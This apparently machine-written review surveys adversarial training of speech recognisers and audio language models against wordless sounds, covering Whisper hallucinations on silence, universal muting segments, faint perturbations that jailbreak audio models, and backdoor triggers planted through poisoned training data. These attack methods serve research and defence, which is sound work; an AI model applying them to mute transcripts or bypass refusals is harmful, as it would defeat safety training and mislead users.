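# Adversarial training of speech models on sounds without words, and whether it protects against unseen attacks

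## Speech models, sounds without words, and what adversarial training is

A speech recogniser is a model that turns audio into a transcript. The most widely used open one is Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022. It has a well-documented fault, which is that it usually writes something even when nobody speaks in a recording. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) ran the large-v3 version on 42 clips of room tone, the faint background sound of an empty room, at six noise levels and seven durations. Whisper wrote words for 61.9% of the clips and at least a punctuation mark for all 42. The text it writes for speechless audio is fluent, and the same phrases recur, such as "thank you for watching".

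That test of Whisper involved no attacker, but attackers can also make wordless sounds on purpose. Some are short segments that stop a recogniser from transcribing speech, and others are faint perturbations that lead an audio language model (one that takes audio as input and answers in text or speech) to answer a request it would otherwise refuse. An obvious remedy is to train the model on such sounds paired with the correct response, such as an empty transcript for the empty room or a refusal for the harmful request. This tends to help against similar sounds. It is much harder to tell whether it also protects against kinds of attack left out of the training, but this is the question that matters to anyone who deploys such a model, because attackers choose their methods after training ends.

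### How a recording becomes text

A microphone delivers a waveform, a long list of air-pressure readings. Whisper, introduced in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), resamples all audio to 16,000 readings a second and cuts it into 30-second segments of 480,000 readings each. A fixed calculation turns each segment into a spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each band of pitch at each moment. Whisper's spectrogram has 80 bands, measured over 25-millisecond windows. A new window starts every 10 milliseconds, which gives 3,000 columns per segment. The first half of the network, the encoder, reduces these to 1,500 positions and computes for each one a list of numbers (1,280 in the large model) that describes the sound there in the context of the rest of the segment. The numbers a model computes in its layers between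 input and output are called its internal representations.

The second half, the decoder, writes the transcript one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it uses the encoder's output and the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Radford and colleagues call it "an audio-conditional language model", which largely explains why it can produce a sentence from a recording of an empty room. Clear speech determines the next token, but when the audio is weak, the probabilities come mostly from what transcripts generally look like, which favours common sentences. The probabilities always add up to one, so some token comes out on top however little the recording contains. Radford and colleagues even encouraged the decoder to rely on text by training it with the preceding transcript in view, hoping that it would use the longer context to resolve ambiguous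 audio. This is sensible for a mumbled word, but a recording without speech has no words to resolve.

Radford and colleagues kept a reduced share of the segments without speech in Whisper's training data and trained the model to predict a special no-speech marker for them, so Zolkepli's statement that silence is not a token the decoder can emit is a little too strong. But the marker doesn't always prevent a false transcript. As Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala (2026) point out in *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection*, the same decoder produces both the transcript and the no-speech probability. The software around the model discards the transcript only if that probability passes a threshold, 0.6 by default, and a recording without speech can fall short of it. Some production software lacks the check altogether; Zolkepli's example is vLLM, a program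 for serving models to many users.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Towards General Auditory Intelligence*, write that an audio language model typically has three parts: an audio encoder, an adapter that converts the encoder's output into vectors the language model can take in, and the language model, which has usually already been trained on text. The language model can receive audio in two forms. Continuous features are the encoder's vectors, nearly unchanged, and they keep the fine acoustic detail. Discrete audio tokens come from a quantiser, which replaces the vectors with entries from a finite codebook. This puts sound in the same form as text but loses some detail. *LongCat-Next* (2026) uses discrete tokens, with eight quantising layers on top of Whisper's encoder. *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* (2026) uses both forms together, with 25 continuous vectors for each second of sound and tokens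 from a codebook of 6,561 entries.

A tiny change to the waveform shifts continuous features by a tiny amount, but after quantisation the same change either vanishes or flips one token into another. It is not obvious whether continuous features or tokens are safer. Both models' encoders also come from Whisper, so how that encoder responds to a strange sound may matter well beyond transcription.

### What counts as a trigger

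A non-linguistic trigger is audio, or a component added to audio, that carries no intended words for a listener but changes a speech model's output. Room tone qualifies if it causes a speech recogniser to output text, and so does a crackle added to a harmless spoken question if it changes the model's answer. A voice reading out a harmful request does not qualify, whatever the accent, because the model is responding to the words.

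The definition depends on what a person hears, because a model may detect words in a sound that seems wordless to a person. In the attack that *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) describes, a person may notice that something is wrong with the audio but cannot recognise any harmful words in it, because the spoken content stays benign. The perturbations studied in *I am bad* (2025) encoded first-person toxic speech that the model could pick up but listeners could not perceive.

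"Trigger" also has an older meaning in security research, where it refers to the pattern that activates a backdoor. An attacker plants the backdoor by tampering with the training data so that the model learns to react to the pattern, and later puts the pattern into an input. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) notes that such attacks need control of both the training data and the test data. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) lists audio cases that include planted sounds of less than a second that resemble birdsong or footsteps. A non-linguistic trigger, as the term is used here, works on a model that nobody has tampered with.

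The phrase "semantically empty but structurally triggering" describes these sounds well enough, but it is not the name of an established method. It covers several lines of work that developed separately. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) sorts attacks by whether they intervene in the words spoken, the manner of speaking, the waveform, or the model's internal representations. Most non-linguistic triggers belong to the waveform group, which the paper divides into perturbations optimised against a model and ordinary processing such as reverberation or a shift in pitch.

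Hallucination on non-speech means producing a transcript for audio in which nobody speaks. It falls outside that scheme because it need not involve an attacker. Speech recognition researchers study it using their own measures. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) used 301,317 recordings without speech, so any text counted as an error and nobody had to judge doubtful cases. Even among jailbreak studies, as Feng and colleagues complain, the models, attack budgets and criteria differ so much that results can seldom be compared directly.

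### Refusals, jailbreaks and the attacker's knowledge

The correct response to a trigger depends on the model. A recogniser should transcribe only what someone said, which may be nothing, while an audio language model may need to refuse, which means declining a harmful request. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model comply with a harmful request its developers trained it to refuse. The attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs that produce the output the attacker wants.

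The attack success rate means little by itself, because a model that refuses every request scores zero. Feng and colleagues therefore also measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Across ten open models, a defensive instruction in the prompt cut the average attack success rate from 24.5% to 6.4% but raised over-refusal from 17.1% to 46.1%, a serious drawback for a voice assistant.

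Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its architecture and training data, while a black-box attacker knows almost nothing about it and can at most send queries and read the replies. Grey-box attackers fall in between. White-box access is a strong assumption for a commercial product, and NIST studies it mainly to see how a system performs in the worst case. However, an attacker without full access to one model can prepare a perturbation on another model, with full access, and then try it on the first.

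An attacker may also know about the defence and design an attack to defeat it. This is called an adaptive attack, and NIST treats it as part of the white-box case. Defences that look strong against older attacks have often failed against adaptive ones. NIST cites work in which Tramèr and colleagues bypassed 13 such defences.

### Training against the worst case

Adversarial training means training on inputs chosen to make the current model fail, paired with the correct response. It comes from image recognition. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it the form that researchers still use, which for speech one can write as

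$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\,\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right]$$

Here x is a recording and y is the correct response to it, both drawn from the training data D. The model is f, and θ is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The perturbation δ is a second waveform that the attacker adds to the recording, ‖δ‖ is its size, and ε is the largest size allowed. The loss L grows as the model's output gets further from y, and E is the average over the training data.

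The inner problem is to find the allowed perturbation that does the most damage to a fixed model. The outer problem is to choose weights that minimize that damage on average. In practice, training alternates between the two, repeatedly attacking the current model and then updating its weights on the attacked recordings, paired with their correct responses. The attack has to be rerun each round because earlier perturbations may no longer cause errors in the updated model. This requires a lot of computation, and NIST adds that the method usually reduces accuracy somewhat on clean inputs.

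Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so the usual method is to approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD changes the input in small steps along the model's gradient, the direction in which the loss increases fastest, and whenever a step leaves the allowed range, it moves the input back to the edge. It might stop at a weak perturbation and miss a much more damaging one. To test this, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses were close together. They concede that isolated points with higher loss may exist. Their evidence also comes from small images with one label each, so it may not apply to a 30-second recording whose correct output is a whole sentence.

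The condition under the "max" specifies the attack family, which is a set of attacks that share one way of producing inputs and one limit on how far the input may change. Mądry and colleagues write it as a set S of allowed perturbations, which the trainer has to choose in advance. If the trainer measures size by the largest change to any single reading of the waveform and sets ε low, S contains every faint disturbance of the recording but not a loud half-second burst placed before the speech. Driving the loss close to zero everywhere in S would stop every attack in S, but it would not guarantee protection against the burst.

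In the 2017 abstract, Madry and colleagues wrote that the guarantee "would protect against any adversary". In the conference version (Madry et al., 2018), they narrowed this to "a well-defined class of adversaries", which is what the formula supports. They also conjecture that a network robust to PGD will withstand every other attack that relies on gradients, but those attacks are different ways of searching the same set.

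An unseen attack comes from a family of attacks that the training did not use, so a new clip from a familiar family does not count. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) trains on perturbations measured in one way, then also evaluates on perturbations measured in two other ways and on common, non-adversarial corruptions. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) makes a more modest extension. It varies the perturbation limit, ε, to train the model on both weak and strong attacks, but keeps the same kind of perturbation.

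People easily confuse adversarial training with two procedures that take less computation. One is training on random noise, which replaces the worst perturbation with an arbitrary one. With 480,000 readings to alter, an arbitrary change is very unlikely to resemble the worst. An early speech experiment, *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition* (2018), compared perturbations that follow the gradient with perturbations of random sign, and performance differed significantly with the same amount of training data. In *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024) trained four recogniser designs with and without background noise, reverberation and changes of speed, then ran a white-box attack that tried to force a transcript of the attacker's choosing. In the most favourable case, noise training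 reduced the attack's success rate from 88.3% to 74.0%. For one design the rate stayed at 100% throughout. Pizzi and colleagues recommend noise training as routine, which is fair because it takes little extra computation and made some attacks harder to carry out, but it did not stop the attack.

The other procedure is ordinary safety fine-tuning, which pairs harmful requests with refusals and leaves the audio unchanged, so δ is always zero. In *Defending speech-enabled LLMs against adversarial jailbreak threats*, Alexos, Peri and colleagues (2025) used 66 spoken harmful questions to test a model fine-tuned this way. It answered 97.0% of them safely when the audio was clean and 48.5% under a white-box attack. The model's refusals therefore depended on details of the waveform that no listener would notice.

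Training a recogniser on noise, music and silence with empty transcripts lies somewhere between these procedures and the formula. The trainer usually runs no gradient search but can still look for failures. Zolkepli, for instance, searched real recordings for clips on which Whisper wrote words or fell into loops. Such a search may miss the worst case by a wide margin, but it covers loud and varied sounds that a small ε would rule out. The trainer can also add δ to the model's internal representations instead of the waveform. Then ε limits the distance between lists of numbers inside the network, and it is far from clear which real sounds, if any, would produce the points that the training covers.

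## Sounds without words that change what a speech model does

The wordless sounds in the literature have little in common except that listeners hear no words in them, and the most useful way to sort them is by origin. Ordinary sounds such as rain, engines, music and silence affect speech models without anyone intending it. Optimised sounds, whether short segments or faint perturbations, come from a search against a particular model. Planted triggers work only if an attacker has tampered with a model's training data. A trainer can record thousands of ordinary sounds, but has to compute optimised ones afresh for each model and usually doesn't know that a planted trigger exists.

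### Ordinary sounds and false transcripts

*Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* reports the biggest test of ordinary sounds. Its 301,317 recordings included animals, machines, weather, synthetic noise and silence. Whisper large-v3 wrote text for 121,378 of them, or 40.3%, not counting outputs with only punctuation. "Thank you" and "thanks for watching" together made up about 35% of the false transcripts, and the ten most common outputs made up just over half. A less common output was a credit line for the volunteers of Amara, a subtitling website. The researchers trace such phrases to the video subtitles in Whisper's training data, which seems right, since "thanks for watching" is rare in other kinds of text. Zolkepli merged several public lists of these phrases into one of 40,891 entries in 100 languages. When Whisper large-v3 ran on 4,421 real recordings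 without speech, 53.6% of its outputs matched an entry exactly.

Duration affected how often Whisper produced text much more than the kind of sound did. Across six categories, the share of recordings that produced text ranged from 31.4% for background environments to 48.9% for sounds with an ambiguous source. When the researchers cut or repeated 200 recordings to fixed lengths, Whisper wrote text for 52.1% of the one-second versions, 11.6% of the ten-second versions and 62.3% of the thirty-second versions. The wording changed with the length too. At most 30.8% of the false transcripts matched what the original recording had produced, so a given sound does not reliably produce the same phrase. Animal sounds are a partial exception, because Whisper sometimes transcribed them as "meow" or "woof". The researchers count this as an error, but a human subtitler might have written the same.

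The 40.3% rate also depends on how the model is tested. Zolkepli measured 89.9% on 1,168 clips of non-speech sound with the same version of Whisper, again counting only outputs with words. Decoding settings probably explain much of the gap. The earlier researchers mostly kept OpenAI's defaults and set the language to English, while Zolkepli did not specify a language.

Adding wordless audio to real speech also causes transcription errors. The researchers attached ordinary sounds to 80 recordings that Whisper had transcribed correctly. One second of added sound led to a detectable hallucination in 0.3% of cases, and thirty seconds led to one in 44.5%. Across all lengths, silence caused hallucinations nearly as often as sound did (17.1% against 21.1%). About two thirds of the hallucinations after silence contained a stock phrase, while four fifths of those after other sounds contained a loop,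 in which the model repeats the same fragment.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala summarise a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, who found invented content in about 1% of Whisper's transcripts. The rate was higher for recordings with long pauses. Roughly 38% of the cases of invented content were potentially harmful or misleading.

Audio language models make the same mistake in conversation. *HalluAudio* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked eleven models what the speaker says in recordings that contained only noise. Ten of them answered correctly less than 9% of the time. GPT-4o-Audio scored 6.04% and Gemini-2.5-Flash 2.14%, though newer models have since replaced both. The eleventh, Llama-Omni2, scored 99.93%. That is weak evidence of general caution, because the same model scored only 12.94% when the question asked about a speaker of the wrong gender. The question about the noise also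 presupposes that somebody is speaking, so some of these failures may be due more to the leading question than to the noise.

### Silence and noise beside a written question

In all of these cases the model was supposed to use the audio. Li, Lin and Lee (2025), in *When Silence Matters*, gave six open models written problems that needed no audio at all, and attached five seconds of silence, five seconds of synthetic noise or a real-world recording. The problems came from standard tests of arithmetic, science and general knowledge. Accuracy fell only slightly, so Li and colleagues also counted how many answers changed between right and wrong:

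$$\text{influence rate} = \frac{n_{ic}+n_{ci}}{N}$$

Here N is the number of questions, n_ic is the number of answers that went from incorrect to correct when the audio was added, and n_ci is the number that went the other way. These changes can cancel out in the accuracy figure. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B solved 79.15% of the arithmetic problems both without audio and with silence attached, but its influence rate with silence was 10.2%, because about 5% of its answers became wrong and another 5% became right. Synthetic noise gave a rate of 9.6%, so silence changed this model's answers at least as often as noise did. On the science questions, silence lowered Phi-4-Multimodal's accuracy from 78.8% to 76.3%, with an influence rate of 15.7%, and noise lowered it to 74.4%, with a rate of 16.6%. Longer or louder audio increased the effect, and larger models were less affected.

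Silence may change a model's answers without carrying any disruptive signal, because a language model that works through a problem step by step can reach a different answer after any small change to its input. Li and colleagues' own results point to this explanation. Adding one sentence of instructions, with no audio, changed Qwen2.5-Omni-3B's accuracy on the arithmetic problems from 79.2% to 77.8%. Taking a majority vote over eight answers cut its influence rate with silence to 4.3%, which also suggests that many of its single answers were already unstable. A control with a few meaningless written words in place of the silence would have shown how much of the effect is specific to audio.

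Sounds without words can also jailbreak a model, getting it to answer harmful requests. In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) typed 350 harmful questions into four open models, Qwen-Audio, Qwen2-Audio and two sizes of SALMONN, and attached between 2 and 14 seconds of silence or random noise. They report that the audio changed the attack success rate (the share of questions that got a harmful answer) by up to 32.58%, with the largest change in Qwen-Audio. Without audio, Qwen-Audio's rate was 19.71%. A relative increase of 32.58% would raise this only to about 26%, but the chart of Qwen-Audio's results extends to around 50%, so the figure must be in percentage points.

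This change is also the largest among many combinations of model, sound and length. Yang and colleagues asked each question five times and counted the attack as successful if any answer was harmful, which raises the rates considerably. Without audio, Qwen-Audio's rate per attempt was 7.47%, well under half its rate per question. Silence affected both Qwen models but had little effect on either SALMONN model, while random noise affected all four. Yang and colleagues did not include Gemini-1.5-Pro, a commercial model with a much better record of refusals, in this experiment, though they tested it in others, so the result can't be used to draw conclusions about it. The result is also weak evidence about current models, since the four open models date from 2023 and 2024.

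The direction of the finding is still worrying, because the harmful question was there in plain text and the audio added nothing to it. To explain the effect, Yang and colleagues plotted the models' internal representations of the questions. Adding audio generally moved these representations far from where they had been, into a region that the researchers suggest safety training does not reliably cover. For SALMONN with silence, the points moved away slowly, which matches the small change in its behaviour. The plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two by a method that does not preserve long distances well, so they illustrate the explanation more than they prove it. If the explanation is correct, a model may fail to refuse simply because its input is unfamiliar, and a great many sounds could have this effect.

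### Sounds optimised against a model

*Muting Whisper* (Raina, Ma and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest demonstration that a sound can be made to control a speech recogniser. It produced one 0.64-second segment for each of eight Whisper models, from the smallest up to the medium size. Each segment would probably sound like a brief burst of static to a listener. When the segment was played before a recording, the transcript came out empty for more than 97% of speech samples that had not been used to make it. A random segment in the same position had no effect.

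Whisper's decoder adds text to the transcript until it produces an end-of-text token, which normally comes after the last word. The segment makes this token the most probable first output, so the transcript is empty. Raina and colleagues call the segment an acoustic realisation of the token. They support this by measuring how strongly the first output depended on each part of the audio. In the medium model, the first output depended over twenty times more on the segment than on the speech when the attack succeeded, and more on the speech when it failed. The attack failed mostly on long recordings, and even then the segment cut the transcript to about half its length or less.

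The segment silenced more than 90% of samples in three other collections of English speech, but the rate dropped to 10.5% when the medium model had to translate French instead of transcribing English. A segment made for one Whisper model was unlikely to work on another unless the search had included both, because a different sound seems to make each model stop. This helps a defender because an attacker needs access to the right model, but it also means that segments made against one model may be of little use for training another.

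Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, extended the attack to two audio language models. A 0.64-second segment silenced practically nothing, but a 3.2-second one silenced Qwen2-Audio almost completely. The attack silenced 98.5% of samples when the other model, Granite-Speech, took the most likely token at each step, but 46.0% when it compared several candidate transcripts with a setting that favours longer ones. Changing ordinary decoding settings therefore stopped about half of the attacks without any training, although the transcripts that were not silenced were often wrong. Ma and colleagues attribute the need for a longer segment to the size of the models, but the models also differ from Whisper in design and training.

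Another segment made Qwen2-Audio ignore a written instruction to translate into French and transcribe the English instead, at nearly its normal accuracy. Other segments silenced mainly certain groups of speakers. One silenced 92.2% of recordings of women and 14.7% of recordings of men, and another silenced 85.4% of English recordings and none of the French ones. A check that uses only a few test recordings could easily miss such a trigger.

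Jailbreaks use optimised sounds too, more often as a faint layer over a spoken request. In *Where Does the Audio Jailbreak Live?*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested one such perturbation on Qwen2-Audio with 520 harmful requests. The attack success rate, as judged by another language model, was 0.8% for the clean recordings and 76.7% for the perturbed ones. One of the researchers checked a sample of the responses by hand, which suggested that the judge had missed some successes and that the true rate was nearer 87%. A listener would hear the same request in both versions, so nearly all of the difference comes from an added sound in which that listener would hear no words.

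Turning sound into discrete tokens does not seem to remove the problem. In *Audio Jailbreak Attacks*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2025) put sixty forbidden questions to the token-based model SpeechGPT. Adversarial audio without harmful speech succeeded at a rate of 0.83, compared with 0.89 for adversarial audio that included harmful speech and 0.23 for harmful speech alone.

### Triggers planted in the training data

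Triggers planted during training can sound just like those that weren't planted. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in the Noise*, added altered recordings to the training data of audio language models so that a particular acoustic feature would later stop the models from refusing requests. Background noise and changes in the rate of speech worked more than 90% of the time on average, while changes in volume hardly worked. The altered recordings barely changed the training loss, so someone watching it would probably not have noticed them.

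Planted triggers are a separate problem, and the first defence against them is control over the training data. Adversarial training could find a planted trigger by luck, but the attacker could have chosen almost any consistent pattern, and nothing in the method steers the search towards the chosen one.

### Are the triggers really empty?

The trainer has to pair each trigger with a correct response, and that response is easy to choose only if the sound really has no content for the model.

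Digital silence contains no message, since every reading in the waveform is zero, yet it changes answers and draws stock phrases from Whisper. Ordinary noise is nearly as clear a case, because the same recording leads to different phrases at different lengths. The muting segment, however, does have a definite content for Whisper, roughly "the transcript ends here", although it contains no word of any human language. A random segment of the same length did nothing, so the effect must come from the particular pattern, which acts as one specific token.

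The strongest evidence for hidden words comes from *I am bad*. The researchers attacked SALMONN-7B, which processes sound partly through Whisper's encoder, and periodically transcribed the altered audio with Whisper during the search. When they set no limit on the size of the change, the transcripts began to contain coherent sentences, many of them hateful and in the first person. Whisper transcribed one altered piece of music, for instance, as a man declaring himself a bigot. SALMONN's other audio component, which labels sounds, also began to list speech among its labels. Jumps in the attack success rate tended to coincide with especially nasty transcripts, and the researchers conclude that the most effective perturbations give the model a hateful persona to continue.

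A coherent transcript is weak evidence that the audio contains anything, because Whisper also writes fluent sentences for meaningless noise. Some of these are in the first person, such as "I'm not sure what I'm doing here", which is among its fifteen most common outputs for recordings without speech. The hateful content is harder to dismiss, since ordinary noise seldom produces it, but the attack was aimed at hateful output. A search with another aim might have hidden different content or none. The content of the transcripts was also only loosely linked to the attack's success. The transcript of the altered music ended as a harmless phrase, said twice, although the attack had grown more successful over the run as a whole.

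The faint perturbations matter more to a defender. When the perturbations were strictly limited, the transcripts and sound labels did not change, but the attack still succeeded on 7% to 40% of the harmful prompts. Even unoptimised random noise succeeded on 8%. These results all come from one model, SALMONN-7B, whose refusals are rather weak. Its underlying language model had little safety training, and the researchers had to select prompts that it declined. The results still show that a jailbreak doesn't require a hateful transcript.

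An unchanged transcript does not prove that a perturbation has no content. SALMONN's language model receives the vectors from Whisper's encoder rather than Whisper's transcript, and these vectors can carry differences that Whisper's decoder ignores when it writes its text. Chen and colleagues tested their perturbation by removing one band of frequencies at a time. Removing the highest of eight bands cut the attack success rate from 76.7% to 5.4%, but the ranking of the bands by effect closely followed how much of the perturbation's energy each contained. When the bands were drawn differently, removing any one of them could ruin the attack, although the result for one very narrow band at the top of the range remains unexplained. The effect seems to depend on most of the perturbation at once, and nobody has yet shown what content, if any, the model takes from it.

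These results are a problem for defences that assume the trigger has no content. The simplest such defence transcribes the audio and checks the text for harmful language. It would catch the hateful transcripts in *I am bad* but miss the faint perturbations. Training on ordinary noise with empty transcripts assumes that the model represents a trigger much as it represents noise. If the model represents an optimised sound more like speech, examples of rain and traffic may teach it nothing about that sound. It would have to learn to tell a real voice from a sound that its encoder represents in much the same way.

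An empty transcript is the wrong label when a muting segment comes before a sentence, because the correct output is the sentence and an empty transcript is what the attacker wants. A recogniser trained only to write nothing when it receives noise has not been trained to ignore the noise and transcribe the speech that follows. None of these experiments tested whether such training makes a recogniser easier to mute, but this is worth checking.

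A better rule is that the model should respond as it would have without the trigger. It should transcribe the sentence, give the same answer to the arithmetic problem and refuse the harmful request. The trainer then does not have to decide whether the trigger is empty, because the label comes from the rest of the input. When the trigger is the whole input, the rule provides no label, and someone has to decide how the model should respond. In *I am bad*, a one-second burst of noise drew toxic output from SALMONN with 14 of 24 harmless prompts, one of which contained no text.

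## Teaching a recogniser to stay silent on noise, music and silence

The simplest way to stop a recogniser from writing sentences for an empty room is to continue its training on recordings without speech, each paired with an empty transcript. For Whisper, an empty transcript means that the decoder should produce its end-of-text token straight away, so the loss for such a recording x is

$$L(x) = -\log p(\text{end}\mid x)$$

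where p(end | x) is the probability of that token at the first step. Training raises this probability until it exceeds that of every word. Companies already do this. As Zolkepli notes, NVIDIA added non-speech audio to the training data of its recogniser Canary-1B-v2 to reduce hallucinations.

This training tests the central idea of adversarial training, that a model can learn the right response to misleading sounds from examples and apply it to new sounds. *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* describes ordinary sounds as "accidental" adversarial examples. The training is not adversarial in the strict sense, though, because it doesn't search for the worst input. A search would add little at the start, since Whisper outputs text for almost every short clip of city noise. It would help more later, when few recordings in the collection still cause errors.

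Zolkepli searched for real recordings on which Whisper large-v3 fails and found far more in AudioSet, a collection of YouTube clips, than in speech collections. AudioSet yielded 4,376 failures per 8,000 clips, while a curated collection of read speech yielded one. GigaSpeech comes from podcasts and YouTube but yielded only 33, because its makers cut the segments to fit the speech. Someone who searched only ordinary speech collections would conclude that the fault is rare and would have almost nothing to train on.

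### Training three attention heads

Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) ran the clearest test of training on non-speech alone in *Calm-Whisper*. They used UrbanSound8K, which has 8,732 clips of city sounds such as air conditioners and street music, each at most four seconds long, and counted any output as a hallucination. Whisper large-v3 produced output for 99.97% of the clips, and for more than half of them it wrote "so". Conformer-CTC-Large, a recogniser of a different design, produced output for 13.52%. It gives each moment of the audio a label, which can be blank, so it can easily write nothing.

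These rates depend heavily on the counting rule, so it is unwise to rank remedies by comparing rates across papers. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala ignore any text that Whisper's no-speech check rejects, and report 76.08% for the same model and collection. In *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders*, Aparin, Popov and colleagues (2026) count a clip as hallucinated unless two of Whisper's confidence scores both mark it as non-speech, and report 95.98%.

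Wang and colleagues suspected that a few attention heads in the decoder cause most of the hallucinations. Attention heads are components that draw on information from other positions, and each of the decoder's 32 layers has 20 that draw on the text so far. The researchers switched off one head number at a time, across all layers, and measured the hallucination rate. The rate fell for eight of the 20 numbers, and by more than 30% for number 1. They call the other twelve robust because the rate rose without them, but it could rise only slightly because the original model had stayed silent on only about three clips.

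Switching off heads 1, 6 and 11 together cut the hallucination rate to 24.10%, and Wang and colleagues therefore attribute over 75% of the hallucinations to "3 of the 20 heads". The phrase makes the fault sound more localised than it is. Whisper's design does not link head 1 in one layer to head 1 in the next, so the three numbers refer to 96 separate heads. The effects of switching heads off are also not additive, since the model hallucinated more with 1 and 11 both off than with only 1 off.

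Switching heads off also damaged the transcription of real speech, so Wang and colleagues turned them back on and trained only those heads, using 105 hours of noise, music and other non-speech sound with empty transcripts. To check the effect on speech, they measured the word error rate (wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken) on two sets of recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of English audiobooks.

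| Version of Whisper large-v3 | Hallucination rate | Word error rate, clear speech | Word error rate, harder speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.97% | 2.12% | 4.07% |
| Three heads off | 24.10% | 3.57% | 5.98% |
| Three heads trained, 3 passes over the data | 69.79% | 2.16% | 4.08% |
| Three heads trained, 5 passes | 15.51% | 2.19% | 4.13% |
| Whole decoder trained, 3 passes | 0.01% | 100% | 100% |

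The version with five passes, named Calm-Whisper, lost almost no accuracy on these recordings, and the number of hallucinations longer than five tokens fell from 742 to 91. Training the whole decoder on the same data resulted in a model that produced text for only about one clip of city noise in the entire collection but could no longer transcribe speech.

Calm-Whisper avoided this outcome because most of the decoder was frozen and training stopped early. After five or six passes, the hallucination rate was levelling off while the word error rate had begun to climb faster. The good result therefore depends on choosing when to stop, since further training would eventually ruin the model. Wang and colleagues chose both the heads and the number of passes using UrbanSound8K, the same dataset they used for the final score, so 15.51% probably makes the method look slightly better than it is.

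The model was not trained on UrbanSound8K, so it did not just memorise the test clips. But its training data also contains everyday noise and music, so UrbanSound8K tests it on new recordings of familiar kinds of sound rather than on an unseen attack. Nobody outside the team has been able to check the result, because the trained model is not public. To compare their own method with it, Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala had to quote the published figures.

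### Why a model that never writes gets a perfect score

A model that never outputs any text would get every clip right on a test that contains only recordings without speech. On real speech, it would miss every spoken word but add no wrong or extra ones, so its word error rate would be exactly 100%. Wang and colleagues report this figure for the fully trained decoder on both sets of audiobook recordings, so that model had almost certainly stopped producing text.

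Training on non-speech alone has the same weakness as the test. Let m(x) be the log-odds of stopping at the first step in the original model, for a recording x, and suppose that training merely adds a constant b to it for every recording. The probability of stopping becomes

$$p(\text{end}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(m(x)+b)}}$$

As b grows, this probability approaches 1 for every recording and the loss on the training clips approaches zero. But b does not depend on x, so increasing it does not teach the model to tell rain from a voice. Zolkepli calls this suppression without discrimination. A model that discriminates has a high m(x) for recordings without speech and a low m(x) for recordings with speech. If the training data contain no speech, the loss falls whether the model learns this difference or just a large b, and a large b is easier to learn.

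A large b might also make the recogniser easier to mute, since the model would already be more likely to stop and an attacker's segment would have to raise that probability by less. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Zolkepli tested this.

The trade-off also appears in a method that involves no training. Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala compared the internal representations in Whisper's decoder when it produced false text with those when it correctly left clips blank, and removed the main difference while the model was running. Applied to every input, this cut large-v3's average hallucination rate over three collections to 0.85%, but the share of clear audiobook recordings rejected as non-speech rose from 0.04% to 10.50%. A gentler version, applied only when Whisper's output already indicated possible non-speech, hallucinated on 4.09% of clips and rejected 2.86% of the same recordings.

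A model can have a low hallucination rate without staying silent. Aparin and colleagues adjusted the encoder's representations, and one of their settings for the small version of Whisper had a hallucination rate of 0.00% on UrbanSound8K. Its word error rate on clear speech was 123.95%. A rate above 100% requires extra words, so the model was writing nonsense. It could still score perfectly because the rule for counting hallucinations uses Whisper's confidence scores, not the text.

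### The cost in real speech

Zolkepli built a benchmark that tests both whether a model invents speech and whether it omits real speech. It includes recordings without speech, as well as 6,267 synthetic clips in 83 languages in which a voice really says one of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent, such as "thank you for watching". A model that suppresses such phrases regardless of the audio will fail on these clips. Another 1,440 clips contain a sound or word repeated a known number of times, so a model loses marks both for looping and for omitting real repetitions.

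One of the models Zolkepli tested, a public Malay fine-tune by the company Mesolitica, was trained partly on non-speech audio. It wrote words for only 9.3% of the non-speech clips, compared with 89.9% for the original large-v3. But it recovered only 41.1% of the spoken phrases and wrote nothing for 58.0% of the clips with repeated speech. Adding two seconds of room tone before and after each spoken phrase lowered its recovery to 35.4%. The original models lost only about one percentage point, which suggests that background noise made the fine-tune more likely to discard the speech next to it.

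Zolkepli blames the non-speech training for these losses, but the comparison cannot show that it was the cause. Most of the spoken phrases are not in Malay, and the fine-tune's training on Malay could have damaged its recognition of other languages. The fine-tune was also built from the turbo version of Whisper, which has four decoder layers instead of 32, so turbo is the right baseline. Turbo wrote words for 80.7% of the non-speech clips and recovered 68.0% of the phrases, so the contrast with the fine-tune remains but is slightly smaller.

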